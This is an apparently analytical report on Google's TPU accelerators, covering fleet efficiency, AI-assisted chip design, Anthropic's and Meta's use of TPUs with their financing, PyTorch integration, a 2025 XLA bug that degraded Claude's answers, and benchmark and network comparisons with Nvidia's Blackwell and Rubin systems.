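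Google found little left to gain from scheduling, where efficiency was already above 95% for jobs of every size. It was highest for very large and very small jobs. The scheduler avoids interrupting the largest jobs because restarting them takes a lot of resources, and the smallest can fit almost anywhere. Medium-sized jobs are interrupted more often.

Measuring program goodput revealed a larger problem, which was that communication limited many of the most expensive jobs. Google changed XLA to overlap communication with arithmetic. Engineers also use the metric to check compiler changes against the 150 most expensive programs in the fleet. In one case, they traced a rise in program goodput to a single change in how XLA simplifies algebra.

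To improve runtime goodput, Google uses Pathways, compiles programs in advance, and saves checkpoints in the background without stopping training.

Outsiders cannot compare Google's overall efficiency with a rival's without Google's fleet figures. One related figure is for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, whose training sustained 57.8% of peak speed over 50 days on TPU v4.

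The metric doesn't depend on TPUs, so a company that runs its own models on a large fleet of Nvidia GPUs could calculate the same three shares. A firm that only sells chips usually can't, because it doesn't control its customers' schedulers or programs.

### Are the models ready when the chip arrives?

In their 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues claim a head start that depends on Google having tuned models ready as soon as a new TPU appears. All four authors work for Google, and they give no measurements of how fast models ran when each chip appeared.

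Some evidence supports these claims. Dean describes researchers adapting models to chips that don't exist yet, and engineers can carry kernels from one generation to the next with small changes.

Google's earlier measurements were less favorable. The 2023 paper tested eight production programs on TPU v4, which Google had deployed in 2020, and only four scaled well to 3,000 chips. The teams responsible for the other four knew what was limiting their programs but hadn't yet fixed it.

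The paper also describes a recommendation model that engineers had tuned by hand and with an automated search. Its SparseCores still sat idle for about 25% of the running time while the main cores finished their share. A newer search that took the hardware into account moved work between the two kinds of core and made the model more than 10% faster. Google says an improvement of that size used to take more than ten experts about half a year.

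Wongpanich and colleagues describe a slow start on new TPUs, which also counts against the claim, although their chart of it contains no real fleet data.

Both accounts can be true if Google prepares its most important models in advance and leaves the rest for later. Testing the claim properly would require Google to publish the program goodput of its largest models at a chip's launch and a year later, along with the same figures for an outside developer on a new GPU.

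The review's comparison also assumes that outsiders get no early access. But a chip maker can give favoured customers simulators, specifications and early chips before release, which would shorten Google's head start even if the chip maker had no model of its own.

### Who pays for each generation

Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many copies a company makes. A hypothetical $1 billion design would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 50,000, but only $1,000 in a run of a million. A company with a large and predictable need for chips can therefore justify designs that a smaller user cannot.

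Google needs a great deal of computing capacity for its own use. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Vahdat said that Google has to double the number of tokens it can serve roughly every six months. He said software and model improvements probably contribute at least as much to that growth as new hardware. *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend $195–205 billion on capital investment in 2026.

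Internal demand also gives each TPU generation a first user. A new chip maker has to persuade a customer to risk an expensive training run on unproven hardware and software. Google can start with its own jobs and find and fix faults before many outside customers depend on the chip.

Having a guaranteed buyer can also hide a weak product. If a TPU generation turns out slow or expensive, Google's teams may use it anyway because the company has already paid for it. Google's nearly 100 outside TPU customers can choose another chip, which gives the company a test of its product that it once lacked.

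More volume also matters because Google is designing more chips. Peddie notes that Google went from a new TPU every two years to two processors in one year. By November 2026 it had announced four systems. Each additional design lowers the average volume per design unless total demand grows too. Selling TPUs to other companies is one way to keep that volume high.

### AI that helps design the chips

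Google uses its own AI systems to improve the chips and software they run on. AlphaChip learns by trial and error where to place the blocks of a circuit on a chip. The survey *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that AlphaChip produced manufacturable TPU layouts in hours, compared with months for earlier methods, and that Google used these layouts in production chips.

Other researchers dispute how much better AlphaChip is than existing tools. A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method from Google's published work and reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial tool generally did as well or better. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the team had not trained the system on other chips beforehand and had used far less computing power. Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts shows that the method works well enough for real chips, but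 not that TPUs would have been worse without it.

AlphaEvolve, a later system, writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a TPU circuit, which engineers checked and included in a forthcoming chip. In a Google DeepMind (2026) update, Dean described later work of this kind as AI running on TPUs helping to design the next generation of TPUs.

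A 1% saving on a very large training run is worth a lot of money, but it is small compared with the gap between two chip generations. Kushnir and colleagues' assistant may matter more if it helps architects compare designs faster. They aim to halve the time it takes to run and interpret simulations, and so far report early experience, mostly with inference chips.

These methods may eventually help rivals more than they help Google. AlphaChip's two lead researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, told Sequoia Capital that their new company, Ricursive, aims to let companies that spend heavily on AI have custom chips without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. They also say faster chip design would let models and chips develop together, which today's long design cycles prevent. Sequoia is promoting Ricursive as an investor, and the company still has to show that its approach works.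 If it does, a rival would need fewer people and less time to copy Google's feedback loop, but would still need a large workload to guide the designs.

### Tools built for insiders

When most of a tool's users work for the company that built it, they can ask its engineers how it works, while outsiders need manuals, stable software and someone to answer their questions. For years, Google published the details of a TPU only after the chip was running Google's own production work. It did not reveal the SparseCore until 2023, six years after the first TPU that contained one.

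Google's preferences also shaped the software. Engineers first programmed TPUs through TensorFlow, Google's earlier AI framework, and later moved to JAX. Most outside developers use PyTorch, which came from Meta. Native PyTorch support for TPUs was still in preview in April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, this new version, TorchTPU, is replacing an earlier route that ran PyTorch models through JAX.

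Selling chips has begun to change these habits. In their 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues wrote that Google might have to publish technical details much earlier if it sold TPUs. In April 2026, Google described the internal design of TPU 8t and 8i while both were months from general release.

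## How well do TPUs work for companies outside Google?

Anthropic, which develops Claude, is the largest TPU customer outside Google and one of Gemini's main competitors. It announced in October 2025, in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, that it would use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Ibarra and colleagues put the split at more than 400,000 chips bought directly and more than 600,000 rented through Google Cloud, and write that Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training.

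The following April, Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, its largest commitment up to then. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of it from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom told investors that how much Anthropic uses will depend on Anthropic's commercial success.

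Orders of this size are strong evidence that TPUs can train and run leading models outside Google. They are weaker evidence that TPUs beat the alternatives, because Anthropic buys every major kind of accelerator and is so short of computing power that it might order a million TPUs even if it slightly preferred something else. In its share-offering prospectus, filed in October 2026, Anthropic describes itself as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The prospectus lists up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*, adds more than $20 billion for AMD chips.

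### What Anthropic has to supply

A customer that rents TPUs through Google Cloud gets a working machine, and Google handles the building, power and repairs. Anthropic is taking on more of this work itself through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips and pays partners to build and run data centres to house them.

The chips cost the most. 정 puts Anthropic's five-year lease of TPUs from Broadcom at $161 billion. Forlini gives $125.2 billion, excluding interest, for the leases under Anthropic Direct. Interest may explain the difference if both figures describe the same contract. Even the lower figure averages $6.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which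 would cover at most half of the lease.

Broadcom is therefore lending Anthropic part of the rent. Under their contract, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years. Anthropic has warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

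Anthropic also has to secure buildings and electricity. Its first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026, and the start-up Fluidstack helps develop and operate its data centres. The chip leases run for five years, but some of the power and building contracts run for 20. Anthropic commits to the buildings before the chips, so it can fill some of the buildings with chips other than TPUs.

Software may be the hardest part to buy. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium, using its own program to choose which chips each job runs on. Forlini quotes Anthropic as saying the program took "years of significant investment to build". Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, and Claude's answers have to be equally good on all of them.

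A smaller company couldn't do most of this, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how TPUs would suit a typical customer. Anthropic also doesn't publish training speeds or goodput for its TPU runs, so outsiders can't compare its training efficiency with Google's.

### Meta, and the companies that declined

Meta is a different test of TPUs because it created PyTorch and has little reason to rewrite its models in JAX, Google's framework. In October 2026 Google announced that Meta was using TPUs to run models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta uses a PyTorch version of SGLang, a program that runs trained models for many users at once, so most models don't need to be rewritten in JAX. The announcement covers running models, not training them, and Meta has more PyTorch experts than almost any other customer.

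Other large companies are at an earlier stage. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale, though it has since reportedly made plans to buy them. Oracle is due to offer TPUs to its cloud customers from 2027. Neither company has yet produced public evidence of how well the chips work.

For years, an outside company could use TPUs only by renting them from Google Cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google delivered the first TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had so far recognised only a small amount of revenue from these orders and expected more in 2027. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own work or to rent out.

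Google also tried to get TPUs into the data centres of smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, but its 2025 talks with CoreWeave and Crusoe made almost no progress. In spring 2026, executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon, according to The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google's Push*. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia GPUs, and that the few people who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees.

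Nick Robbins of CoreWeave pointed out that the biggest TPU users, including Anthropic and Meta, are also among the biggest buyers of GPUs. He said he would find it hard to invest in anything else even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%. Anthropic's contracts support his point. 정 reports that the company has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two GPU clouds, Nscale and Lambda.

There are two reasons to discount these refusals. Nvidia is the main supplier of all three companies, an investor in them, and in some cases a customer. Their view of demand is also skewed, because a developer who wants TPUs would normally go to Google Cloud rather than Nebius. Still, the refusals matter to anyone lending money for TPUs. If a tenant goes bankrupt, a GPU owner can find another fairly easily, but a TPU owner has far fewer potential tenants.

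Google has dealt with this by promising data centres' lenders that it will pay the rent if the tenant can't. These guarantees rose from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to as much as $44 billion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). The Information reports that Google has also agreed with a large investment firm to fund a joint venture that would lease TPUs to customers. Google is using its credit to create a market that Nvidia already has, and a chip start-up could not do the same.

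### Three ways to run PyTorch on a TPU

Most outside developers use PyTorch, so they depend heavily on how well it connects to XLA. Google has tried three approaches to connecting the two. Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices and then prints one number from the result.

*PyTorch/XLA.* On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as it reaches it. PyTorch/XLA instead records operations until the program needs a result, for example to print it, and then hands them to XLA to compile and run together. This gives XLA a larger piece of the program to optimise, but errors and delays can show up far from the line that caused them. Ibarra and colleagues report that when Google used this method for vLLM, another widely used program for serving models, low-level improvements were hard to make and TPUs didn't fit the way vLLM divides work among processes.

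With TorchAX, the developer still writes PyTorch, but each matrix is a JAX array in a PyTorch wrapper. TorchAX intercepts each matrix multiplication and calls the JAX equivalent. Google could then reuse the faster, more mature code it had already written for JAX.

PyTorch and JAX handle changing data differently. While a model generates text, vLLM keeps adding to the KV cache, its record of earlier tokens. A PyTorch program can change the cache directly. In JAX, a function is expected to take the old cache and return a new one, so vLLM's TPU code had to present the cache to JAX in that form. Ibarra and colleagues write that layers of translation like this caused many problems. SGLang avoided them by building a separate version of its software in JAX, but then had to maintain two versions.

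TorchTPU connects to PyTorch through the interface PyTorch provides for new kinds of hardware. Matrices on a TPU are ordinary PyTorch matrices, and PyTorch sends their multiplication to the TPU just as it would to a GPU. A developer can run operations one at a time while looking for bugs, then have PyTorch compile the whole program for speed. PyTorch's usual tools for dividing a model among chips also work. SGLang and vLLM can therefore reuse most of the code they already have for GPUs.

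Google planned to release TorchTPU as open source in October 2026, and the PyTorch versions of SGLang and vLLM for TPUs appeared that month. A company that started using TPUs a year earlier would have had to use one of the older routes, which Google is now replacing.

### Why native PyTorch still needs TPU experts

TorchTPU changes the developer's interface, but XLA still compiles the program, and Pallas kernels still perform much of the computation where speed matters most. Engineers can reuse most existing kernels in TorchTPU, though they may have to adapt the data layout and retest each one.

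Some open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, still need extra engineering work to run efficiently on TPUs. Qwen3.5's attention layers have 32 query heads, which look up information, but only two sets of stored data for them to search. If engineers divide the heads among eight devices, each device gets four. Two sets of data can't be split evenly among eight devices, so four devices need a copy of the first set and four need a copy of the second. vLLM could already make these copies, but its TPU version didn't use that feature until engineers fixed it, so the devices exchanged data unnecessarily.

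The same model wasted memory because the TPU's vector unit works on tiles 128 numbers wide. Each device had too little data to fill a tile, so half of every tile in the cache was padding. Engineers rearranged the cache so that the 128-wide side held tokens, which were plentiful enough to fill it. This doubled the number of cache pages that fitted in memory, from 5,141 to 10,283. With 128 requests in progress, throughput rose by 16.5%, and the median wait for the first token fell by 95% because requests no longer queued for memory. At low load, the new layout made each token about 3% slower.

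None of this work involves the developer's PyTorch code, and a developer who loads Qwen3.5 today benefits without knowing about it. A company with its own unusual model has to find such problems itself or wait for Google's engineers to find them.

### The compiler bug that degraded Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude's users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs. One, unrelated to TPUs, sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, according to a summary by InfoQ (2025). Another was Anthropic's misconfiguration of its own TPU servers, which made Claude occasionally produce tokens that didn't belong in the answer, and the third was a bug in XLA.

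To write each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and the program picks at random from the most likely ones. On TPUs, Claude's probabilities were spread over several chips, and an exact sort to find the most likely tokens was slow. Anthropic instead used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the highest values without sorting the whole list.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token when it was supposed to always choose it. Claude computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector unit works in 32 bits, so XLA converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. This mismatch in precision caused the error.

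For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4006, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and a later step keeps only the 16-bit values that are at least as high, the later step discards the most likely token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4006. Google's engineers found a similar bug in which XLA skipped a rounding step inside a fused kernel.

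Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 it rewrote this part of its code to fix the precision problem properly and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a more serious bug, which sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug was hard to catch. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The error came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests, and a trial on a small share of its servers, missed the problem. The three bugs appeared on different platforms at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to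 a single cause.

The XLA bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic reversed the change for that model on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, according to a timeline published by FAUN.dev. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and moved some other operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Its engineers also sent Google's XLA team a short program that reproduced the error.

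Anthropic could see that the answers were wrong and could stop using the faulty operation, but only Google could repair the compiler. Ordinary customers can't read the code of XLA's TPU back end, so they can't look for faults there. During the investigation, Anthropic also discovered that exact top-k was no longer very slow, so it had been using a riskier operation to avoid a slowdown that had mostly disappeared. A team inside Google might have heard about the improvement sooner, though this is a guess.

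The incident is weaker evidence against TPUs in particular, because Google's own teams also run into compiler bugs, and companies that train on Nvidia GPUs also depend on another firm's closed software. Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip made the complaints harder to interpret, but it also kept a bug in one compiler from affecting every Claude server.

### What SemiAnalysis measured

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published what it described as the first test of Ironwood's inference performance by an outside firm. Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300, on a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers. Ironwood ran the model with an early version of TorchTPU. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

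Cost depends on how fast each user's answer appears. A chip that handles more requests at once produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. The test therefore compared the chips at equal speeds per user. The first four rows of the table are SemiAnalysis's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
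| Cost per million tokens, with a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, at 20 tokens per second per user | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Implied cost of the chip per hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Implied tokens per second per chip, at 100 tokens per second per user | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,270 |

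At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood costs 19% less per token than the B200 and 34% less than the B300. This advantage comes entirely from its lower price, because each Ironwood chip produces about 14% fewer tokens than a B200 at that speed. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood is about 5% faster than either GPU and gives 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Ironwood users wait the longest for the first token.

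The hourly costs follow from SemiAnalysis's ratios. At the slower speed, Ironwood produces 1.05 times as many tokens as a B200 and 1.50 times as many per dollar, so an hour on a B200 costs 1.43 times as much as an hour on Ironwood. SemiAnalysis also gives results using Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour. Comparing the two sets of results shows that an outside buyer pays about 17% more, or $1.21.

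These costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a very large buyer would pay for each system's parts, power and operation. A small company that rents by the hour would pay a different price. The result is fairly sensitive to these estimates. If Ironwood cost $1.48 an hour instead of $1.21, its lead over the B200 at 100 tokens per second would disappear. Even with SemiAnalysis's own estimates, the B200 is cheaper at a median response time of around 30 seconds.

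Engineers from Google and its partners also spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for Qwen3.5 on this test. Some of the changes would help many models. For example, moving a collective operation to the SparseCores raised throughput by 4–14%. Other changes were narrower. One set of settings, adjusted specifically for Qwen3.5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, raised throughput by 13% when the system handled four long requests at once. Another raised it by 9% with four requests but lowered it by 5% with eight. A customer with a different model shouldn't expect the same performance on the first day.

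Using 8-bit arithmetic helps Ironwood, which has no native 4-bit mode. Nvidia's chips have one and keep their lead when they use it, though the quality of the answers drops somewhat. The TPU 8i will have 4-bit arithmetic, so this limit should apply mainly to Ironwood.

The test also left out disaggregated serving, a method that large services use to run models more cheaply. It uses separate groups of chips for the two parts of answering a request. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time and spend most of their time reading memory. Separating the two prevents a long new prompt from interrupting the answers that other users are waiting for, which can happen when the same chips do both.

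SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, which split the work this way, with Ironwood, which did not. The two were competitive at short and long response times, but in the middle range the GB300 gave about 30% more performance per dollar. At least part of this comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood, so the gap could be wider for an outside buyer. SemiAnalysis expects the gap to close within months as Google releases better software, but SemiAnalysis's September results don't show it closing.

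None of these results measure training. Inference depends heavily on memory speed and on how requests are grouped, while a large training run also depends on all-reduces across thousands of chips and on recovering quickly from failures. Ironwood's most distinctive hardware feature, its 9,216-chip pod, barely matters in a test of this size.

### Techniques Gemini had first

Google has served Gemini for years with software that splits prefill from decode. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in a September article that work to make this software available to outsiders had begun only a couple of months earlier. At that time, customers using public software could rent the same chips that Gemini's engineers used but could not yet run them in the same way.

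When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the prefill chips have to send the KV cache to the decode chips. Google has now released TPU-Sync, a library that copies the cache directly from one set of TPUs to another. It can also move the cache from HBM to the host computer's cheaper memory. This helps when a system has too many users for all their conversations to fit in HBM, and it avoids reprocessing a long conversation each time the user replies.

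Speculative decoding was also unfinished in the public software, although Google researchers helped invent it. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the small model guesses four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and adds the correct fourth, then the process repeats. The output is the same as the large model would have produced alone. This saves time because the chip spends most of each decode step reading the large model's weights from HBM, and it can check several tokens after reading them once.

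The public software also lacked prefix caching for some newer models. Prefix caching saves time when many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, because the server processes that text only once. Qwen3.5 makes this harder because some of its layers keep a running summary of past tokens instead of a full record, and the model overwrites the summary as the conversation continues. Google's engineers solved this by saving copies of the summary at regular points, which uses extra memory.

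These gaps probably matter less to Anthropic than to most customers. The 2025 incident shows that Anthropic writes its own code for generating text on TPUs, so it doesn't have to wait for vLLM or SGLang. The gaps matter most to companies that want to run open models on rented TPUs. Until 2026 there were few such companies, and Google had little reason to serve them.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was deliberate. Google built its internal software for its own data centres and models, and adapting it for outsiders takes work even if nobody wants to keep it secret. The publication of TPU-Sync and the PyTorch software suggests that Google now sees more to gain from selling chips than from keeping these methods to itself. If so, outsiders should get future techniques sooner, though still after Google has used them for Gemini.

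### Buying from a competitor

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all at once its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has agreed to spend at least $269 billion on their cloud services. Forlini quotes Anthropic's concerns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn enough about its business to "inform their competitive strategies".

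On the July 2026 earnings call, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's first priority was to allocate what it needed "to compete at the frontier". Ghoshal reports that Google would sell more TPUs as demand and its own needs allowed. A signed contract gives a customer some protection, but a customer that needs more chips during a shortage has to wait until Gemini's needs are met.

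Google can also estimate roughly how much training and serving a large customer plans to do from the size and timing of its lease. This may matter more for customers who rent through Google Cloud than for those who lease from Broadcom and use their own buildings. Anthropic's move toward its own data centres reduces what Google can see, but Google still designs the chips and writes the compiler.

Google, however, profits when Anthropic does well, because it earns money from the chips and cloud contracts and has invested in Anthropic. It may invest more, and according to Rijo, it can make $30 billion of that funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google may also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. Those would be Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's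 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Cutting off Anthropic's chips would therefore cost Google a great deal, but Google could still put Gemini first when supply is tight.

Selling to competitors also helps Google keep its stack ahead. Making more chips lowers the design cost per chip. Outside users find bugs that Google's own teams miss, as Anthropic did with approximate top-k. And a company that can rent good TPUs has less reason to spend years building an alternative. Anthropic still avoids relying on TPUs alone. It uses four families of chips and, The Information reports, is talking to Samsung about manufacturing a chip of its own.

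If Claude can train on the same hardware as Gemini, Google loses the advantage that TPUs provided over competitors. Google still pays less per chip and gets new chip generations and software earlier than outsiders do. But for a competitor that only wants to train a good model, those are smaller obstacles than having to design a chip, a network and a compiler.

Google's relationship with Anthropic may become harder to manage as Anthropic grows. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Google designs its chips around the models its own researchers expect to build, and with a customer that large, it would have to design partly around Claude. Its chip architects would then need to know several years ahead what Anthropic's models will look like, but Anthropic has good reason to keep those plans from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude.

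## Does Nvidia reach the same result by a different route?

The cloud companies that turned TPUs down rent out Nvidia's systems instead. Nvidia links a small group of GPUs much more tightly than Google links the chips in a pod, then joins many such groups over a more conventional network. How well that works for training depends on how much data a run has to send between groups.

### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

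Nvidia's counterpart to ICI is NVLink. In a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of 18 switch chips, and each switch chip connects to all 72 GPUs. To send a block of data, a GPU spreads it over all 18 switches, which pass it to the receiving GPU without routing it through any others. Every pair of GPUs is equally close, so it doesn't matter which GPU in the rack does which part of the work.

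The wiring limits the size of the group. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, counts about 5,000 copper cables in a single rack, with a combined length of two miles. Copper carries signals at these speeds for only a metre or two, and adding a 73rd GPU would require another layer of switches because the first 72 take up every port.

Nvidia joins the racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet. In the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, this outer network gives each GPU 1.6 terabits per second, according to WWT, which resells Nvidia systems. That is 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 1,500 GB/s over NVLink.

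Nvidia and Google use the word "pod" differently. Nvidia's Rubin SuperPOD is eight racks with 576 GPUs, and NVLink connects GPUs only within each rack, while one ICI network connects all the chips in a Google pod.

### TPU 8t against Rubin

The table's figures for TPU 8t are Google's, from Gupta and Mugazambi, and those for Rubin are from Nvidia's current specification page. Bandwidths are for one direction. Speeds are "dense", meaning the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 petaflops, is "sparse", meaning it applies only when the chip can skip some of the work.

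| | TPU 8t | Rubin GPU | Rubin relative to 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit, petaflops | 12.6 | 35 | 2.8× |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, petaflops | about 6.3 | 17.5 | 2.8× |
| Peak speed, 16-bit, petaflops | about 3.2 | 4 | 1.3× |
| HBM, GB | 216 | 288 | 1.3× |
| HBM bandwidth, GB/s | 6,528 | 19,200 | 2.9× |
| Bandwidth inside the group, GB/s | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1.25× |
| Bandwidth between groups, GB/s | about 50 | 200 | 4× |
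| Chips in the group | 9,600 | 72 | 1/133 |
| Group's peak speed, 4-bit, exaflops | 121 | 2.5 | 1/48 |

Several of the TPU figures are estimates. Google's table gives only a 4-bit speed, so the 8-bit and 16-bit rows are estimated by halving the speed each time the number of bits doubles, as happens between 8-bit and 16-bit on Ironwood. The two bandwidth figures apply Google's stated gains over Ironwood in full. NAND Research lists the same ICI speed for TPU 8i.

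Nvidia has also changed its figures. An earlier version of its table, which Wccftech reproduced, gave Rubin 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. The page now lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. With the earlier NVLink figure, Rubin's lead inside the group would be 50% instead of 25%.

Rubin is faster in every single-chip row, and its lead in 4-bit arithmetic is close to the "roughly 3:1" that Tom's Hardware reported. The gap in memory speed comes partly from Google's choice of HBM3E, which is older than Rubin's HBM4. Tom's Hardware, citing a Next Platform analysis, describes the choice as a way to improve yield and lower the cost of each chip.

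Matching a set of Rubin GPUs on 4-bit arithmetic takes 2.8 times as many TPUs. Those TPUs would have about the same total memory bandwidth as the GPUs, about twice the memory capacity and 2.2 times the bandwidth between chips in the group. So TPU 8t is a smaller chip with more communication bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. Rubin's lead shrinks to about a quarter in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters to developers who don't trust low-precision training.

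### Which network suits which exchange

Inside one rack, Rubin GPUs can run an all-to-all exchange at full NVLink speed. When the exchange spans many racks, almost all the data leaves its rack, so the outer network limits the speed. In a torus, bisection bandwidth sets the limit, and the limit per chip falls as the slice grows. The table gives each chip's maximum send rate in GB/s, assuming both networks work perfectly and Nvidia's outer network has full bandwidth everywhere.

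| Size of the exchange | TPU 8t | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 64 TPUs or 72 GPUs | 400 | 1,500 |
| 512 TPUs or 576 GPUs | 200 | about 230 |
| 9,600 TPUs or 9,216 GPUs | about 67 | about 200 |

The last TPU figure assumes a pod of 20×20×24 chips, the most compact shape that 9,600 chips allow. Rubin is well ahead at both ends of the table and roughly level in the middle. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models. A developer who keeps all the experts for a batch of text inside one rack gets the full 1,500 GB/s.

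The result is different for summing gradients. A model with a trillion weights needs about 10 TB of memory for training, which one Rubin rack or an 8×8 sheet of 64 TPUs could hold. If the developer runs 16 copies, on 16 racks or on an 8×8×16 slice, each chip has to combine its share of the 4 TB of gradients with its counterparts in the other 15 copies, which means sending about twice that share.

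- On Rubin, each GPU's share is 56 GB. The exchange has to leave the rack, and at 200 GB/s it takes about 0.56 seconds.
- On TPU 8t, each chip's share is 62.5 GB. The exchange runs along the third dimension of the torus, where two links give 400 GB/s, and takes about 0.31 seconds.

TPUs are faster at summing gradients across copies of the model but slower at the exchanges within each copy, for which the TPU network's other two dimensions provide 800 GB/s, compared with NVLink's 1,500 GB/s. Chips have to wait for the exchanges within a copy but can keep doing arithmetic during a gradient sum, so Nvidia's network is faster where delays slow training more. However, Rubin finishes its arithmetic sooner, so a slow gradient sum has less time to run before the chips have to wait for it.

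Google's advantage is greatest for jobs that need fast links among more than 72 chips and fewer than 9,600. For traffic that leaves the pod, a TPU 8t has about a quarter of a Rubin GPU's bandwidth. A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of memory, which can hold the weights and running averages of a two-trillion-weight model but leaves no room for data. Developers can use pipeline parallelism to spread the layers of larger models over several racks.

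In 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs that NVLink joined only in groups of eight. DeepSeek did not need a pod, but its engineers had to work hard to limit traffic between the groups.

### CUDA and the people who write for it

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007 as a platform for running general programs on its GPUs. A programmer writes a kernel as the work of a single thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. The GPU's circuits and caches handle the scheduling and data movement that XLA has to plan on a TPU, so a mediocre kernel still runs tolerably well.

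Most model developers don't write CUDA directly. They write PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries: cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for common neural-network operations and NCCL for collective operations. XLA plans a whole program at once, while CUDA gives developers a large set of fast routines and lets them write their own when none fits.

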